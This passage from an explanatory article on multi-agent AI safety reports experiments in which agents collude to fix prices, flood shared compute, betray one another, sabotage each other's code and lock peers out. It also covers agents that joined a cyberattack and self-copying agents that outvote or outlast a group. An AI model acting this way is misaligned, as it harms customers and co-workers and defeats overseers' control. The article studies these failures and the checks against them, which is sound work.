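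Distrusting whoever disagrees with the majority does not always work, because the minority is sometimes right. Anthropic also had groups of four agents discuss and vote on a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and only facts known to single agents showed that the other was better. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups using other models only 17 to 36%, although a single agent given all the facts was almost always right. Giving less weight to lone dissenters would help agents cope with a liar but make them do even worse on this task.

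### Selfish agents and shared resources

A self-promoting agent would probably try to take more than its share of a resource the whole group needs, such as computing time. Anthropic tested agents that had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

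The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does. They all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

The agents in both experiments were so similar that they all acted selfishly at once, which left no restrained majority to hold back a selfish minority. A better test would include a few agents that take more than their share and let the rest exclude them by giving up something of their own.

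Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny. A united majority like this could stop a member from undercutting the others, but customers would be worse off.

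When agents come into conflict, the outcome may depend more on speed and access than on numbers. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon began to sabotage one another's work, and in many runs one agent ended the conflict by locking the other two out. All three had different goals, so the two that lost were not a united majority, but the result shows that two agents cannot rely on outnumbering a third if it can revoke their access first.

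Some newer models settled the conflict better. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved after four hours. When OpenAI agents joined in a real cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, some took their peers' participation as a reason to continue. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) reports knowing of no evidence that any agent tried to stop the group.

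### Checking work instead of voting on it

Large teams can avoid some of these problems by using an independent check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent assigned work to the other 999, which used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and an automatic grader checked their submissions.

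The grader judged proofs without counting votes, so an agent with a correct proof needed no support from other agents. A faulty proof should have failed even if 999 agents had supported it. Other controls also applied to every agent, regardless of how many were aligned. Each agent worked in a separate virtual machine without internet access, and a program checked every command and file edit before it ran.

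The team had no planted saboteurs, so the experiment does not show how well it would have coped with any. A saboteur would have struggled to get a false proof accepted, but it could have claimed tasks without doing them or filled the database with misleading notes. Most work also lacks a test as strict as Lean's. When Anthropic set 45 agents to search for security flaws in software, the agents reviewed one another's findings and a separate AI agent made the final decision, so the result depended heavily on that agent's judgement.

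### When the minority can multiply

In most of these experiments, researchers planted a fixed number of faulty agents and gave the group a short task. None of the experiments tested agents that copy themselves, which could gain votes as well as resources. For example, a group of ten can tolerate three faulty agents. If the group has one self-promoting agent and that agent adds five copies of itself, six of the 15 members are now self-promoting, but a group of 15 can tolerate only four.

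A growing minority would exceed the limit even in a much larger group. In the earlier copying model, self-promoting agents with a 25% copying advantage grow from 1% of the population to more than one-third in 18 rounds.

Operators could prevent this by giving each original agent a single vote, however many copies it makes. The group would then need a reliable way to tell which agents are copies of which. Lamport and colleagues made a similar assumption, that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. But an agent that controls its own copying can keep copying itself after it loses the vote. To enforce the result, the other agents or the people in charge must be able to shut down its copies or cut off their computing power.
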